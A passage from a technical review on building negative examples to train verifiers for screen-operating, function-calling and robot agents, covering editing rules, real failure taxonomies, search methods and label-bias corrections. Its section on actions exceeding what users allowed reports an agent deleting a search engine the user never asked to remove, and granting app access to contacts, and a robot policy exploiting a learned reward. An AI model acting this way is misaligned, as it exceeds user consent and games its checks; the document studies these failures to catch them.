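Nobody can rerun a scene recorded with a real robot, so Pacaud's team keep the recorded movement unchanged. They either change the instruction so that it no longer fits, or replace the final image with the first one, as if the robot had achieved nothing. Adding simulated failures brings the total to over 36,000 examples, about half of them failures.

The two sources work much better together. The table shows the share of correct judgements on three tests with real recordings:

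| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure training | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Confirming failures in a simulator evidently isn't enough if the simulated images look unlike real ones. UR5-Fail is the most realistic of these tests for movements, because its failures come from a robot acting on its own. The fully trained verifier correctly judged 77% of the movements in that test, no better than GPT-4o, though it did better on plans.

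Changing the instruction can also produce wrong labels. If a robot picks up a cup to put it on a shelf, the first half of the movement is just as correct for "put the cup in the sink". *CounterAlign* (2026) therefore treats some relabelled examples as a mixture of correct and incorrect ones and uses a training method that doesn't require identifying which are which. *RoboReward* (2026) uses a model to check that each new instruction and score fit the video.

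*FailureGen* (2026), a newer approach, takes the movements from a recording of a real failure and uses a video-generating model to show them in another scene. This avoids staging each failure again, but the generated video doesn't prove that the same movements would fail there.

### Playing the video backwards

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a model to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed, from 0 to 1. For a successful video with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. To imitate lost progress, they stop the video at a random frame and play the preceding few frames backwards. If a robot picks up a cup in a ten-frame video, stopping at frame 8 and rewinding three frames makes the robot seem to grasp the cup and then lose it. The labels rise to 0.8 and then fall to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

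Rewinding videos requires no failed runs, but some of the results are physically impossible, such as water flowing back into a jug. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the model will never be given such videos in use. However, the model also has to recognise real failures, which can look different from rewound videos. A dropped cup falls and may roll away, while a cup in a rewound video returns neatly to its place.

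Reversing a video doesn't always make the action incorrect, either. A rewound video of a robot scrubbing a plate still shows scrubbing, but its labels decrease. Pacaud's team also use reversal to create positive examples, by swapping the first and last images and changing "open drawer" to "close drawer".

Rewinding still helped in Zhang's tests. The team compared the model's ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful simulated runs with the correct order. The model scored 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning with the model's rewards raised the success rate from 12% to 68% across five tasks, although a person also signalled when the robot had succeeded.

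Rewinding can't show a robot handling the wrong object. *Robometer* (2026) adds real failures and comparisons between tasks, which only partly solves the problem. In a drawer task described in *CriticHack* (2026), training a robot on Robometer's scores made it succeed more often but also choose the wrong object more often.

### Ranking movements by distance

Seven numbers can describe a robot's movement at one moment: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for whether the gripper is open. Two sensible movements will almost never match exactly, so *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) ranks movements instead of labelling them correct or incorrect.

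For each recorded moment, a robot model proposes several movements. The team group similar movements, keep one from each group and compare those in pairs. In each pair, the movement with the smaller root mean squared error from the recorded one counts as the better one. The team made 20 million comparisons from about 40,000 recordings.

The movement closer to the recorded one isn't always better. Suppose a gripper has to get past a bottle, and the recorded movement goes 3 cm to the left. Going 3 cm to the right would also work, but going straight ahead would knock the bottle over. Straight ahead is 3 cm from the recorded movement and right is 6 cm from it, so the rule ranks the collision above the movement that works.

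In 40 trials on a real arm, the verifier raised the task success rate from 35% to 60%, but that rate doesn't measure how well the verifier detects failures. A majority vote among the first proposals, not the verifier, decided whether the gripper opened or closed.

*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) labels each movement with the final outcome of its run instead of using the distance rule. Both ways around the bottle can then count as correct, but good movements in failed runs are labelled incorrect.

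### What is peculiar to screens

| Action | Can a rule recognise an equivalent action? | Can a developer confirm that an edited action fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Within one element, if its box is known; rarely across different routes | Only in an app that a program can reset and inspect |
| Function call | Often, by comparing values or results | Yes, if the function runs in a test environment |
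| Robot movement | Rarely, since distance says little about the outcome | Yes in a simulator, but not for a real recording |

Agents that operate screens, call functions or control robots can all reach a goal by several routes, and for all of them the developer's choice of rules determines the mix of errors in the negative examples. Click positions are a particular problem on screens, because a tiny shift can land on a different button while a large one may change nothing. Robots have a milder version of this problem when they touch objects, and function calls don't have it.

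Access is the other difference, since most commercial apps don't let a developer read or reset their state.

Even with a suitable clock app, FailGen's method wouldn't transfer directly. Suppose a program replaced the click on the time field at step 2 with a click on "Sat", then continued with the recorded steps. The time field wouldn't be selected when the program typed "6:00", and the recorded click on "Sat" would deselect Saturday, so the run would fail even though the edited click was valid. To test the click fairly, an agent would have to continue from the new screen, and the label would again depend on how good that agent was.

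## Real failures that the rules leave out

Editing rules produce only mistakes that a developer has thought of, so it helps to compare those mistakes with the ones agents make on live computers. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Tianpeng Bu and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud collected about 1,500 runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, and had a model label the type of each error. For 300 failed runs, people also marked the error horizon, which is the number of steps the mistake stayed hidden.

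The team applied the same procedure to three datasets used to train agents. AgentNet contains recordings of people using computers, and AgentTrek contains runs guided by web tutorials. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) created the third, a phone dataset, by turning successful recordings into examples of mistakes and corrections.

The errors in the training data were mostly low-level slips, such as a click in the wrong place, and were immediately recognisable. The agents' own failures more often involved bad planning or misjudged progress on the task, and many became apparent only after several steps.

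Errors in *GUI-Reflection* surface early because of how it edits recordings. In one method, a model rewrites the goal so that a recorded action no longer fits, and the example shows the agent recognising its mistake at the next step. In the other, the developers insert an action that does nothing, such as scrolling at the bottom of a page, and the agent again notices straight away. Neither method can produce a mistake that stays hidden for five steps.

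The evidence on error types is weaker because Bu's team present it as a t-SNE plot, which places similar examples close together. Such a plot can reveal kinds of error that the training data barely cover, but it doesn't show how big the gap is, because the area a group of examples takes up doesn't correspond to its share of the data.

### Eleven types of error

Bu's team also turned the failed runs into a benchmark, GUI-RobustEval. Experts found the action that caused each failure and gave it one or more of 11 labels. The benchmark's 1,216 test cases place an agent at four points after the mistake, so they probably come from about 304 runs. Those runs have 518 labels in total.

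All three datasets in the comparison train agents, so the claim that training data for verifiers have the same gaps is an inference. To check it, the table lists each type of error beside the closest editing rule. "Recovered" is the share of cases in which an agent that took over after the mistake still completed the task, averaged over five strong agents.

| Type of error | Share of labels | Recovered | Closest editing rule |
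|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, imprecise position | 20% | 35% | Click just beside the element |
| Action with no effect | 13% | 43% | Repeated click or extra scroll |
| Missed step, such as saving | 13% | 29% | Typing before selecting the field; early stop |
| Wrong interface element | 12% | 43% | Click moved to another element |
| Unsuitable shortcut, command or function | 10% | 23% | Wrong action type, in part |
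| Wrong file, cell range or slide | 8% | 13% | Moved click, if it happens to land on another file |
| Wrong value or option | 7% | 23% | Moved click for options, nothing for typed values |
| Poor knowledge of the app | 6% | 23% | None |
| Misunderstood goal | 4% | 17% | Steps borrowed from another task |
| Typing error | 4% | 45% | None |
| Failure to stop | 3% | 11% | Redundant actions after the end |

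Five types of failure have no matching rule or only a partial one: unsuitable tools, wrong files or cells, wrong values, poor knowledge and typing errors. Together they make up 34% of the labels. Collecting an agent's own attempts at recorded steps would supply some of the missing examples.

Even where a rule exists, it may not produce the mistake agents make. One agent had to export a slide as "res.png". It opened the right dialog and chose the right format, then went to click "Save" without entering the file name. Cutting the demonstration short and adding a stop action wouldn't produce this example. Listing every available action as a negative would, but the click on "Save" would be one of dozens of wrong actions on that screen, most of which an agent is far less likely to choose.

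The table also weakens the claim that real failures are about planning. Half of the labels are for imprecise positions, wrong elements, ineffective actions or typing errors, so a verifier trained only on simple slips would still have many errors to catch. But agents recovered from these four types about 40% of the time, compared with 22% for the rest. A verifier would therefore be most useful for the remaining types, which the rules cover worst.

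These shares shouldn't be used as targets for a training set. They come from runs that experts prepared for a benchmark, and one mistake can have several labels. The runs also cover desktop tasks, and terminal commands and keyboard shortcuts are rarely used on phones, where most of the verifiers in this field work.

### Errors that surface later

Another agent had to save a report on processor use to the Desktop. It typed a command that wrote the file to the current folder, apparently assuming this was the Desktop, but the current folder was the user's home folder. A command like this normally runs without an error message, so a verifier that compares the screens before and after would probably approve it. The mistake becomes obvious only when somebody looks on the Desktop, but a verifier could catch it earlier by reading the command and working out which folder the terminal was in.

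GUI-RobustEval measures the effect of such a delay. A program restores the computer, replays the run up to the mistake, and then replays zero, one, three or five further steps. A new agent takes over with the history of earlier actions and tries to finish the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and, in the last column, the percentage of cases in which the new agent's first thought acknowledged the error.

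| Agent | 0 steps | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 50.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 38.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 5.9 |

The paper defines the "0 steps" condition in two ways. In one place the agent takes over right after the mistake, and in another it takes over after correct steps only. If the second definition is right, part of the drop between the first two columns comes from the mistake itself rather than the delay. The drop from one step to five is not affected by this ambiguity, and over those four extra steps the first four agents in the table lost between 27% and 34% of their successes.

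Detecting an error isn't enough to repair it. GPT 5.1 alone detected 33.9% of errors, about as many as when paired with Jedi-7B, a model that locates elements on the screen. But after five steps it had completed only 11.2% of the tasks, compared with 29.1% for the pair. A verifier's warning would probably also do little for an agent that can't carry out the repair.

Over long horizons, adding more negative labels at the step where the mistake occurs may not help, because the verifier can't reliably detect a mistake that nothing on the screen or in the history reveals yet. It needs training examples from later screens, with the mistake in the history, to learn when the evidence has become clear. Recorded demonstrations contain almost no such examples. Inserting a wrong screen from another recording helps a little, but it covers only the first step after a mistake.

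### Repeated actions and the 72.3% figure

The synthetic failures in *Don't Act Blindly* all leave the screen unchanged. The paper supports this choice with a figure from 1,265 task runs, where it attributes 72.3% of the failures to agents that timed out because they kept repeating actions that had no effect.

*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well phone agents remember information. In 72.3% of failures, the agent reached its step limit. Liu's team attribute these timeouts to inefficient exploration and to agents that never settle on a working sequence of actions. They don't report how many of the timeouts involved repeated actions with no effect.

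Their own example of a timeout is a different kind of failure. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had to save a recording as "MyTestAudio". It tried to delete the default name, "Record1", one character at a time, and ran out of steps before it could type the new one. If each click removed a letter, the screen changed every time and the agent was making progress, but too slowly. A negative example with an unchanged screen wouldn't teach a verifier to reject those clicks.

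The 72.3% also depends heavily on which agents took part. Timeouts made up 22.6% of failures for Agent-S2 and 93.9% for AppAgent. The benchmark gave 11 agents 128 tasks each, and 1,265 is the number of first attempts that failed. Eight of the agents each completed fewer than 7% of the tasks and accounted for 78% of those failures, so the average mostly reflects weak agents. The tasks are also long, averaging 36.2 steps even by the reference route, so agents can easily run out of steps.

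The share of failed runs that time out differs in other benchmarks. In *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents on professional engineering software, 55.3% of failed runs on a screen reached the turn limit, compared with 35.9% of failed runs on a command line. A run can also time out despite having done what the task required, as was true of 11.8% of the timed-out runs that the team graded on the command-line tasks in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026).

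The closest match for the original claim is in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), which sorted the failures of phone agents by cause. In more than a quarter of the failures on the phone's screen, the agent repeated an identical action until it ran out of steps. That share is large enough to justify including such examples in training, and it is a much better basis than 72.3% for deciding how many to include.

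Different agents also fail in different ways on the same tasks. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, mapped the screens of ten phone apps and compared 3,718 runs by 11 models with the valid routes through them. UI-TARS-1.5-7B strayed from those routes in about 51% of its steps. GLM-5.3-Flash strayed in 7% when the instructions spelled out each step and in 13% when they stated only the goal. Qwen3.8-27B had more trouble with loops, which took up about three quarters of its steps in the runs where it got stuck. Negatives that suit one of these agents would fit another poorly.

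Loops occurred in 65% of all failed runs and in 21% to 27% of successful ones, depending on the instructions. A loop can change the screen at every step. In the alarm task, for example, an agent could open the Timer tab, return to the list of alarms and open the Timer tab again. Every click works and changes the screen, so a verifier needs the history, not just the latest pair of screenshots, to detect the loop.

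### Harmless slips and irreversible payments

An agent that taps an empty part of the screen wastes a step, but one that confirms a payment to the wrong person may lose the money. A matching rule labels both actions "incorrect", and the usual training loss treats them alike. The usual test scores also ignore the difference, so a verifier that catches 99 stray taps and misses one wrong payment is scored as catching 99% of the errors.

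Error types describe what went wrong but don't measure how much damage it did. In one run from *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, an agent typed a formula into cell C2 instead of D2 and could repair it with a single undo. Deleting the wrong file would also be classified as a "wrong target" error.

A developer could label severity separately, or give costly mistakes more weight in the loss. Another option is to demand more confidence before a costly action. Let p be the probability that the action is correct, C the cost of carrying out a wrong action and R the cost of blocking a correct one. Going ahead has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and blocking has an expected cost of pR, so the agent should go ahead only if

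p > C / (C + R)

If R is 1, the threshold is 0.5 for a stray tap with a loss of 1, and 0.99 for a wrong payment with a loss of 99. The higher threshold works only if the verifier's probabilities for payments are accurate near 0.99, and checking this would take a large number of labelled payment screens.

Such examples are scarce, partly because researchers avoid them. Zhang and colleagues stop their agents before any payment, order or change of authorisation. Liu's team chose apps that work without a login, which rules out many purchases. These precautions are sensible, but they mean neither benchmark can measure how often an agent would pay the wrong person.

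Collecting negatives on recorded screens avoids this problem. An agent can propose tapping "Pay" on a screenshot of a checkout page without making a payment, and a labeller can mark the proposal as irreversible. But someone has to add that label, because comparing the proposal with the reference action can't show whether it is irreversible.

### Actions that exceed what the user allowed

An action can also be wrong because the user never agreed to it, even though it helps with the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a photo to a friend, and the messaging app requests access to every contact on the phone. Tapping "Allow" advances the task, keeps the goal within reach and has the intended effect, so it is not incorrect under three of the four definitions of an incorrect action. The fourth definition compares the action with the reference. If the person who recorded the task tapped "Allow",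 as many people would, the action passes that comparison too, and the verifier learns that granting access is correct.

Setting up test phones in advance can also reduce the number of permission requests that agents face. Liu's team, for example, granted its apps access to files, location and other services before the runs began.

No rule can assign this label from the screen alone, because the same tap is fine for a user who has agreed to it. The agent's permissions have to come from the instruction or a separate policy. A developer could adapt the goal-rewriting method from *GUI-Reflection* by adding "without sharing my contacts" to the goal, which would turn the recorded tap on "Allow" into a negative example. In that paper, Wu, Ma and colleagues rewrote goals for a different purpose, to create examples of natural mistakes by someone unfamiliar with an app. The adaptation would take little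 work, but it would teach the verifier only explicit prohibitions, and users rarely list everything an agent mustn't do.

Agents also overstep when they don't realise they have finished. In a case from *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, a user complained that Chrome always opened a particular website at startup. The agent had already selected the right setting, but it went on to the list of search engines. When OpenCUA took over at that point, it deleted Bing, although the user hadn't asked for that.

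The benchmark classifies the deletion as a failure to stop, the same category it would use for an agent that keeps scrolling harmlessly. An automatic check that looked only at the startup setting would count the run as a success. A verifier that checks for progress could still detect the deletion, since removing a search engine doesn't advance the task. It couldn't use lack of progress to detect the error in the contacts case, because the unauthorised action there does advance the task.

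### Searching for new errors in a live environment

Bu's team propose to find errors by letting agents make them. Their system, Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis or RoTS, works on computers that a program can reset to a saved state:

1. An agent attempts a task four times, and a model judges whether each run succeeded.
2. On the successful runs, the agent proposes several actions at each screen and a verifier judges them. A screen where many of the proposals are wrong is "fragile".
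3. The program returns to a fragile screen by replaying the actions that led there, then lets the agent continue. Some of these new branches fail in ways that the first four attempts didn't.
4. On the failed runs, another model compares neighbouring branches to locate the mistake and writes advice on how to recover. An agent continues from that point with the advice.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for 32 rounds.

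To avoid returning to the same screen every time, the system adds a bonus for screens it has rarely tried:

score = (1 − r) + 0.25 √( ln(Vₚ + 1) / (V + 1) )

Here r is the share of proposals that the verifier approves, V is how often the system has branched from this screen, and Vₚ is the same count for the screen before it. Take two screens that both have a Vₚ of 10. The verifier approves half of the proposals on the first and three quarters on the second. If the system has branched once from the first screen and never from the second, their scores are 0.77 and 0.64, so it picks the first again. After ten branches, the first screen's score has dropped to 0.62, so the system picks the second.

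Each round adds one exploring branch and one recovery branch, for a total of 68 runs per task. With 20,000 tasks and three agents, this produced about 2.2 million usable steps, of which the team trained on 800,000. The computing cost $48,100 and took 16 days:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Running open-weight models | $19,900 |
| Paid access to other models | $21,700 |
| Cloud computers for the tasks | $6,500 |

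That is about 6 cents per training example, which a company can easily afford but is far more than a simple edit costs. The breakdown also leaves out the annotators who prepared files and starting states for the tasks.

Agents do seem to learn something from the examples that they don't learn from human mistakes. Bu's team trained an agent on 90,000 ordinary steps from AgentNet plus 10,000 steps in which people corrected their own errors, and it completed 16.1% of OSWorld's tasks. When they replaced those 10,000 with corrections from RoTS, it completed 18.8%. With a training set made entirely by RoTS, success rose from 17.1% without corrections to 21.4% when they made up a tenth of the data, but fell to 14.8% when they made up 30%. Even the finished agent sometimes went back from a page that just hadn't fully loaded, much like the phone agent that learned to press Back too often.

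These results are for agents. RoTS removes the steps that its two critics judge incorrect because an agent shouldn't imitate them, but a verifier needs those steps as negative examples. A developer who kept them would be relying on a model's labels, though. In a check of 200 steps, the critic that judges plans agreed with people 88.7% of the time, and the one that judges execution agreed 90.6% of the time.

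RoTS can find errors that no developer thought of, but it is worst at finding the ones its own critic misses. If the critic wrongly approves a certain kind of mistake, the screens where agents make that mistake appear safe, so the search is less likely to branch from them.

The label also doesn't separate severe errors from trivial ones. Under its instructions, the critic should reject a risky action that the task doesn't clearly support, but that action gets the same 0 as a click on a button that isn't there. The system also can't explore real payments or messages to real people, because it has to rewind the computer thousands of times and a reset can't undo them.

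## How skewed and mislabelled examples bias the verifier

Rule-generated negatives can bias a verifier in four ways. They can contain the wrong mix of errors, be combined with the wrong proportion of correct actions, be mislabelled, or contain traces of editing that reveal the label. These problems distort the verifier's scores differently, and fixing one often doesn't reduce the others.

### The wrong mix of errors

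How many errors a verifier misses depends on which errors it meets:

missed-error rate = Σ (share of errors of a given type × miss rate for that type)

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Type of error | Share of rule-made errors | Share of real errors | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong element | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Stopping at the wrong time | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Repetition | 20% | 20% | 15% |
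| Bad planning | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The verifier misses 11% of rule-made errors (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15) but 31% of real errors, and planning errors account for 24 of those 31 points. A developer who tested it only on more rule-made errors would not discover the higher miss rate.

The usual remedy is to reweight the examples by multiplying each one's loss by its error type's real share divided by that type's share in the rule-generated data. Wrong-element and stopping errors then get a weight of 0.5 and repetition gets a weight of 1, so repetition counts for relatively more in training. This can help if getting better at catching one type of error makes the verifier worse at catching another, but probably not much if it already handles all three about as well as it can.

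Reweighting can't help with planning errors because there are no examples to reweight, and the weight would be 0.4 divided by 0. Even if the verifier caught every error of the other three types, it would still miss 24% of real errors. Reweighting the test set doesn't reveal the problem either, because the average over the three types it contains only rises from 11% to 12%.

A handful of planning examples would make the weight finite but very large. If planning errors made up 2% of 1,000 negatives, each of those 20 examples would get a weight of 20, and together they would supply 40% of the total weight. A single wrong label among them would then matter about as much as 39 wrong labels among the wrong-element clicks. Collecting more planning errors would be much safer than weighting a few so heavily.

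*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes instead adjusting a trained classifier's outputs using unlabelled data from actual use. It treats each class as a mixture of hidden subclasses and assumes that only their proportions change. This could correct for a shift in errors from wrong elements to repeated actions, but not for a type of error absent from training.

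The formula for the missed-error rate also assumes that a verifier misses rule-generated and real errors of the same type equally often. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong. The researchers trained small language models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles. In 20% of the solutions, they inserted artificial errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step.

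The artificial errors were good imitations. For each of three models, the team took 100 real multiplication errors and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same step. At least 95% of the real errors appeared, digit for digit, among the artificial ones. But the trained models still recognised real errors less often:

| Model and task | Artificial errors recognised | Real errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
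| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The team attribute the drop to the program inserting mistakes at random, whereas a model's mistakes tend to depend on the problem. Giving more weight to the steps that recognise and correct errors made little difference. The 95% figure covers only multiplication, so the Sudoku result could partly reflect kinds of error that the program never produced.

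These models were also judging mistakes made by a near copy of themselves, and they often repeated the original mistake when they tried to correct it. A verifier that judges a different agent may do better. Still, the result means a rule can produce the right types of error in the right proportions and leave the verifier unprepared for real errors. In the invented example, if the verifier missed 30% of real wrong-element errors instead of 10%, its overall miss rate would rise from 31% to 37%.

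### The wrong proportion of correct actions

Many developers train verifiers on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions, as Wang's team did for GAIA. This calibrates the verifier's scores to a 50% rate of correct actions, so the scores are too low if more than half of the agent's actions are correct.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. Let s be the verifier's score, t the share of correct actions in training and u the share in use. Then

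corrected score = s(u/t) / [ s(u/t) + (1 − s)(1 − u)/(1 − t) ]

Suppose a verifier trained on data in which half the actions are correct gives an action a score of 0.4, and 80% of the agent's actions are correct. Corrected for this difference, the score is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.24), or 0.73. A system that blocks every action with an uncorrected score below 0.5 would reject this action even though it is probably correct.

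The table applies the formula to agents of different quality.

| Share of the agent's actions that are correct | What a score of 0.4 really means | Score at which an action is as likely right as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 93% | 0.05 |

If the threshold stays at 0.5, upgrading the agent leads to more unnecessary rejections, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Thresholds based on how much harm a mistake would do need the same correction. If a payment should go ahead only when it is 99% likely to be correct, and the agent is right 80% of the time, the uncorrected score must exceed 0.96.

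The correction never changes the order of the scores, so plain best-of-N selection doesn't need it. Wang's version needs the correction because it uses the first candidate whenever the verifier judges none correct, which happens too often if the scores are too low.

A developer may not know what share of the agent's actions are correct. Saerens and colleagues estimate this share from unlabelled examples. They start with the share in the training data, use it to correct the classifier's scores, take the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. In a test on artificial data, they trained a classifier on two equally common classes and then applied it where one class made up 80% of the examples. The method estimated 77%, and accuracy rose from 89.5% to 90.7%. Correcting the scores with the true share would have given 91.0%.

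Both the formula and the estimate assume that each class otherwise looks the same in training and in use. Edited negatives often violate this assumption. If the agent makes planning errors that the verifier scores at 0.9, the method counts them as mostly correct and overestimates how often the agent is correct.

It is safer to have people label a few hundred of the agent's own actions, then measure what share are correct in each score band. This recalibration doesn't require correct and incorrect actions to look the same as they did in training, but it is imprecise with small samples. If 73% of 50 actions in one band are correct, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Recalibration also treats all actions with the same score alike, so it can't separate a planning error from a good action if the verifier scored both at 0.9.

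### What happened to bug detectors

Software researchers faced the same two problems earlier, when they trained models to find bugs. Real bugs are scarce, so they inserted artificial ones into correct programs. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) measured the effects of the error mix and the class balance separately.

Researchers studied several kinds of bug, including variable misuse, where a programmer writes the name of the wrong variable. A detector trained on equal numbers of correct programs and programs with inserted bugs was almost perfect on a test set made the same way. When they replaced the inserted bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub, recall (the share of bugs found) fell by 56 percentage points and precision (the share of warnings that were justified) fell by 7. They then added correct code until bugs were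 about as rare as in practice, and precision fell to 3%.

The low precision is mostly due to how rare bugs are in the team's final test set, which has 336 programs with variable misuse and 61,539 without. A detector trained only on inserted bugs found 35% of the bugs with a precision of 3.4%, which implies that it flagged about 5.4% of the correct programs. With the same detection and false-positive rates, its precision on a balanced test set would be 87%.

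Agents make mistakes far more often than programmers misuse variables. If one action in five is wrong, and a verifier catches 35% of the wrong ones while rejecting 5.4% of the correct ones, 62% of its rejections are correct. The drop in precision to 3% therefore exaggerates the effect class balance would have on an action verifier, and the loss of recall on real errors is more relevant.

The team's remedy was to train twice, first on 147,409 inserted bugs and as many correct programs, then on 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct programs. To see which change mattered, they compared several versions:

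| Training for variable misuse | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs, balanced | 3% | 35% |
| Inserted and real bugs mixed together | 6% | 24% |
| Inserted bugs, then inserted bugs at a realistic balance | 36% | 6% |
| Inserted bugs, then real bugs at a realistic balance | 65% | 14% |

Correcting only the balance raised precision from 3% to 36%, but recall fell to 6%. Using real bugs in the second stage improved both. Mixing the real and inserted bugs together barely helped, presumably because inserted bugs outnumbered real ones by more than 200 to 1. A detector trained on the real bugs alone flagged nothing, so the inserted bugs were still necessary.

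The final detector found fewer than half as many bugs as the one trained only on inserted bugs, which may make it the worse choice if missed errors do serious harm. It did much better on another kind of bug, a wrong operator such as "<" in place of "<=". Precision rose from 10% to 52%, while recall fell only from 49% to 44%.

A realistic balance also improved the ranking, which Bayes' rule can't do. Average precision, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose from 7.4 to 21.0 for variable misuse as the team added correct programs to the second stage. The detector probably learned more about what correct code looks like from the extra programs.

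Two other studies of bug detectors largely agree. *DeepMutants* (2021) found that detectors do best on the kind of artificial bug they were trained on, and that training on more realistic artificial bugs makes them better at finding real ones. In *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (2022), artificial bugs were crucial, but detectors also needed further training on real bug fixes. Performance improved with up to about 100 artificial bugs per piece of code, then declined.

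An action verifier could be trained the same way, first on edited negatives and then on a smaller set of the agent's own actions, labelled by humans. If one action in five is wrong, finding 626 mistakes means checking about 3,100 actions, which takes 26 hours at 30 seconds each. I think this would be a good use of an annotator's week, although nobody knows whether 626 mistakes would be enough for actions on a screen.

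### Labels that are wrong at random

Matching rules also mark some correct actions as incorrect, and the damage depends on which ones. Let q be the true probability that an action is correct, given everything the verifier can see. If the rule mislabels a share r of correct actions at random and never accepts an incorrect one, a well-trained verifier learns the score

s = (1 − r)q

Suppose r is 0.2. An action that is 90% likely to be correct gets a score of 0.72, and one that is 60% likely gets 0.48. Their order doesn't change, so best-of-N selection still picks the same action. But a threshold of 0.5 now blocks the second action, so the developer has to lower it to 0.5 × (1 − r), or 0.4.

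The rule may also accept some incorrect actions, as a loose click tolerance does. If it accepts a share e of them at random, the score becomes e + (1 − r − e)q. The score still rises with q as long as r + e < 1.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived the formula with r for a similar problem. They wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but weren't in it yet. They treated the listed proteins as known positive examples and all others as unlabelled, because any of the others might also belong.

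Recorded demonstrations have the same structure. An action that matches the reference is almost certainly correct, but one that doesn't match could be correct or incorrect, so it is effectively unlabelled. Rules that label every mismatch as incorrect treat these unlabelled actions as known negatives.

Elkan and Noto recover the true probabilities by dividing each score by 1 − r. They estimate this constant as the average score of known positive examples that the classifier wasn't trained on. In an artificial test with a true value of 0.2, an estimate from 20 such examples was 0.193.

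The estimate assumes that known positive examples are unambiguous, but screens often aren't. If the verifier can't tell from the screenshot and history whether the recorded action was right, it gives that action a low score, which lowers the estimate. Dividing by an estimate that is too small then makes every corrected score too high.

Elkan and Noto also describe a way to retrain with better labels. Suppose 1 − r is 0.8 and the verifier gives a mismatch a score of 0.6. The true probability for such an action is 0.75 before anyone compares it with the reference. Since valid actions are less likely to end up as mismatches, the probability for this one is lower:

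(r × 0.75) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375

The developer then includes the action twice, as correct with a weight of 0.375 and as incorrect with a weight of 0.625.

### Labels that are always wrong

These corrections work only if every correct action has the same chance of matching the reference. In on-screen tasks, that chance depends on how many people would choose that action.

In step 2 of the alarm task, the agent can set the time or the day first. Suppose, using invented figures, that the time and day both still need setting on 90% of the screens that look like step 2 to the verifier, and that 95% of people then start with the time. On the other 10% of screens, the form is already right and only "Save" remains.

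| Action | Probability that it is correct | Chance that the recording agrees, if it is correct | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the time field | 90% | 95% | 0.855 |
| Click "Sat" | 90% | 5% | 0.045 |
| Click "Save" | 10% | 100% | 0.100 |

The verifier now scores saving an unfinished alarm higher than a good first step. Its scores reflect which action people usually take, rather than which actions work, as the developer intended. If nobody in the recordings ever clicked "Sat" first, that click would score zero, and dividing the score by a constant would leave it at zero.

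*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses the harder case in which the known positives are a biased sample. Many existing methods estimate each example's chance of being labelled. For screen actions, a developer could estimate these chances by having several people record the same task. But a valid route that nobody recorded still looks like a mistake, so someone has to judge it directly or run it.

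Wrong labels in a test set can also hide the harm. Suppose a verifier misses 20% of real errors and accepts 80% of valid alternatives. If 23% of the test's negatives are valid, as in the earlier rough estimate for one phone agent, the measured miss rate is

0.77 × 20% + 0.23 × 80% = 34%

A second verifier that also misses 20% of real errors but rejects every valid alternative would appear to miss only 15%. The verifier that had learned the rule's mistakes would therefore score better on the test. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct such measurements if the proportion of positives among the unlabelled examples is known. Estimating that proportion for a verifier again requires people to check a sample of the mismatches.

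### Two loss functions and a wrong label

Sun and colleagues blame binary cross-entropy for part of the damage, and trained BBCritic with a different loss, InfoNCE. They argue from the gradient, which determines how much training raises or lowers each score.

In binary cross-entropy, let s now be the verifier's raw score, which σ(s) turns into a probability. The loss for an action labelled incorrect is L = −log(1 − σ(s)). The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so

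dL/ds = σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) / (1 − σ(s)) = σ(s)

If the verifier gives a valid but mislabelled action a probability of 0.9, training pushes the action's score down with a strength of 0.9, regardless of how the other candidates score. Training keeps lowering the score until the probability is close to zero.

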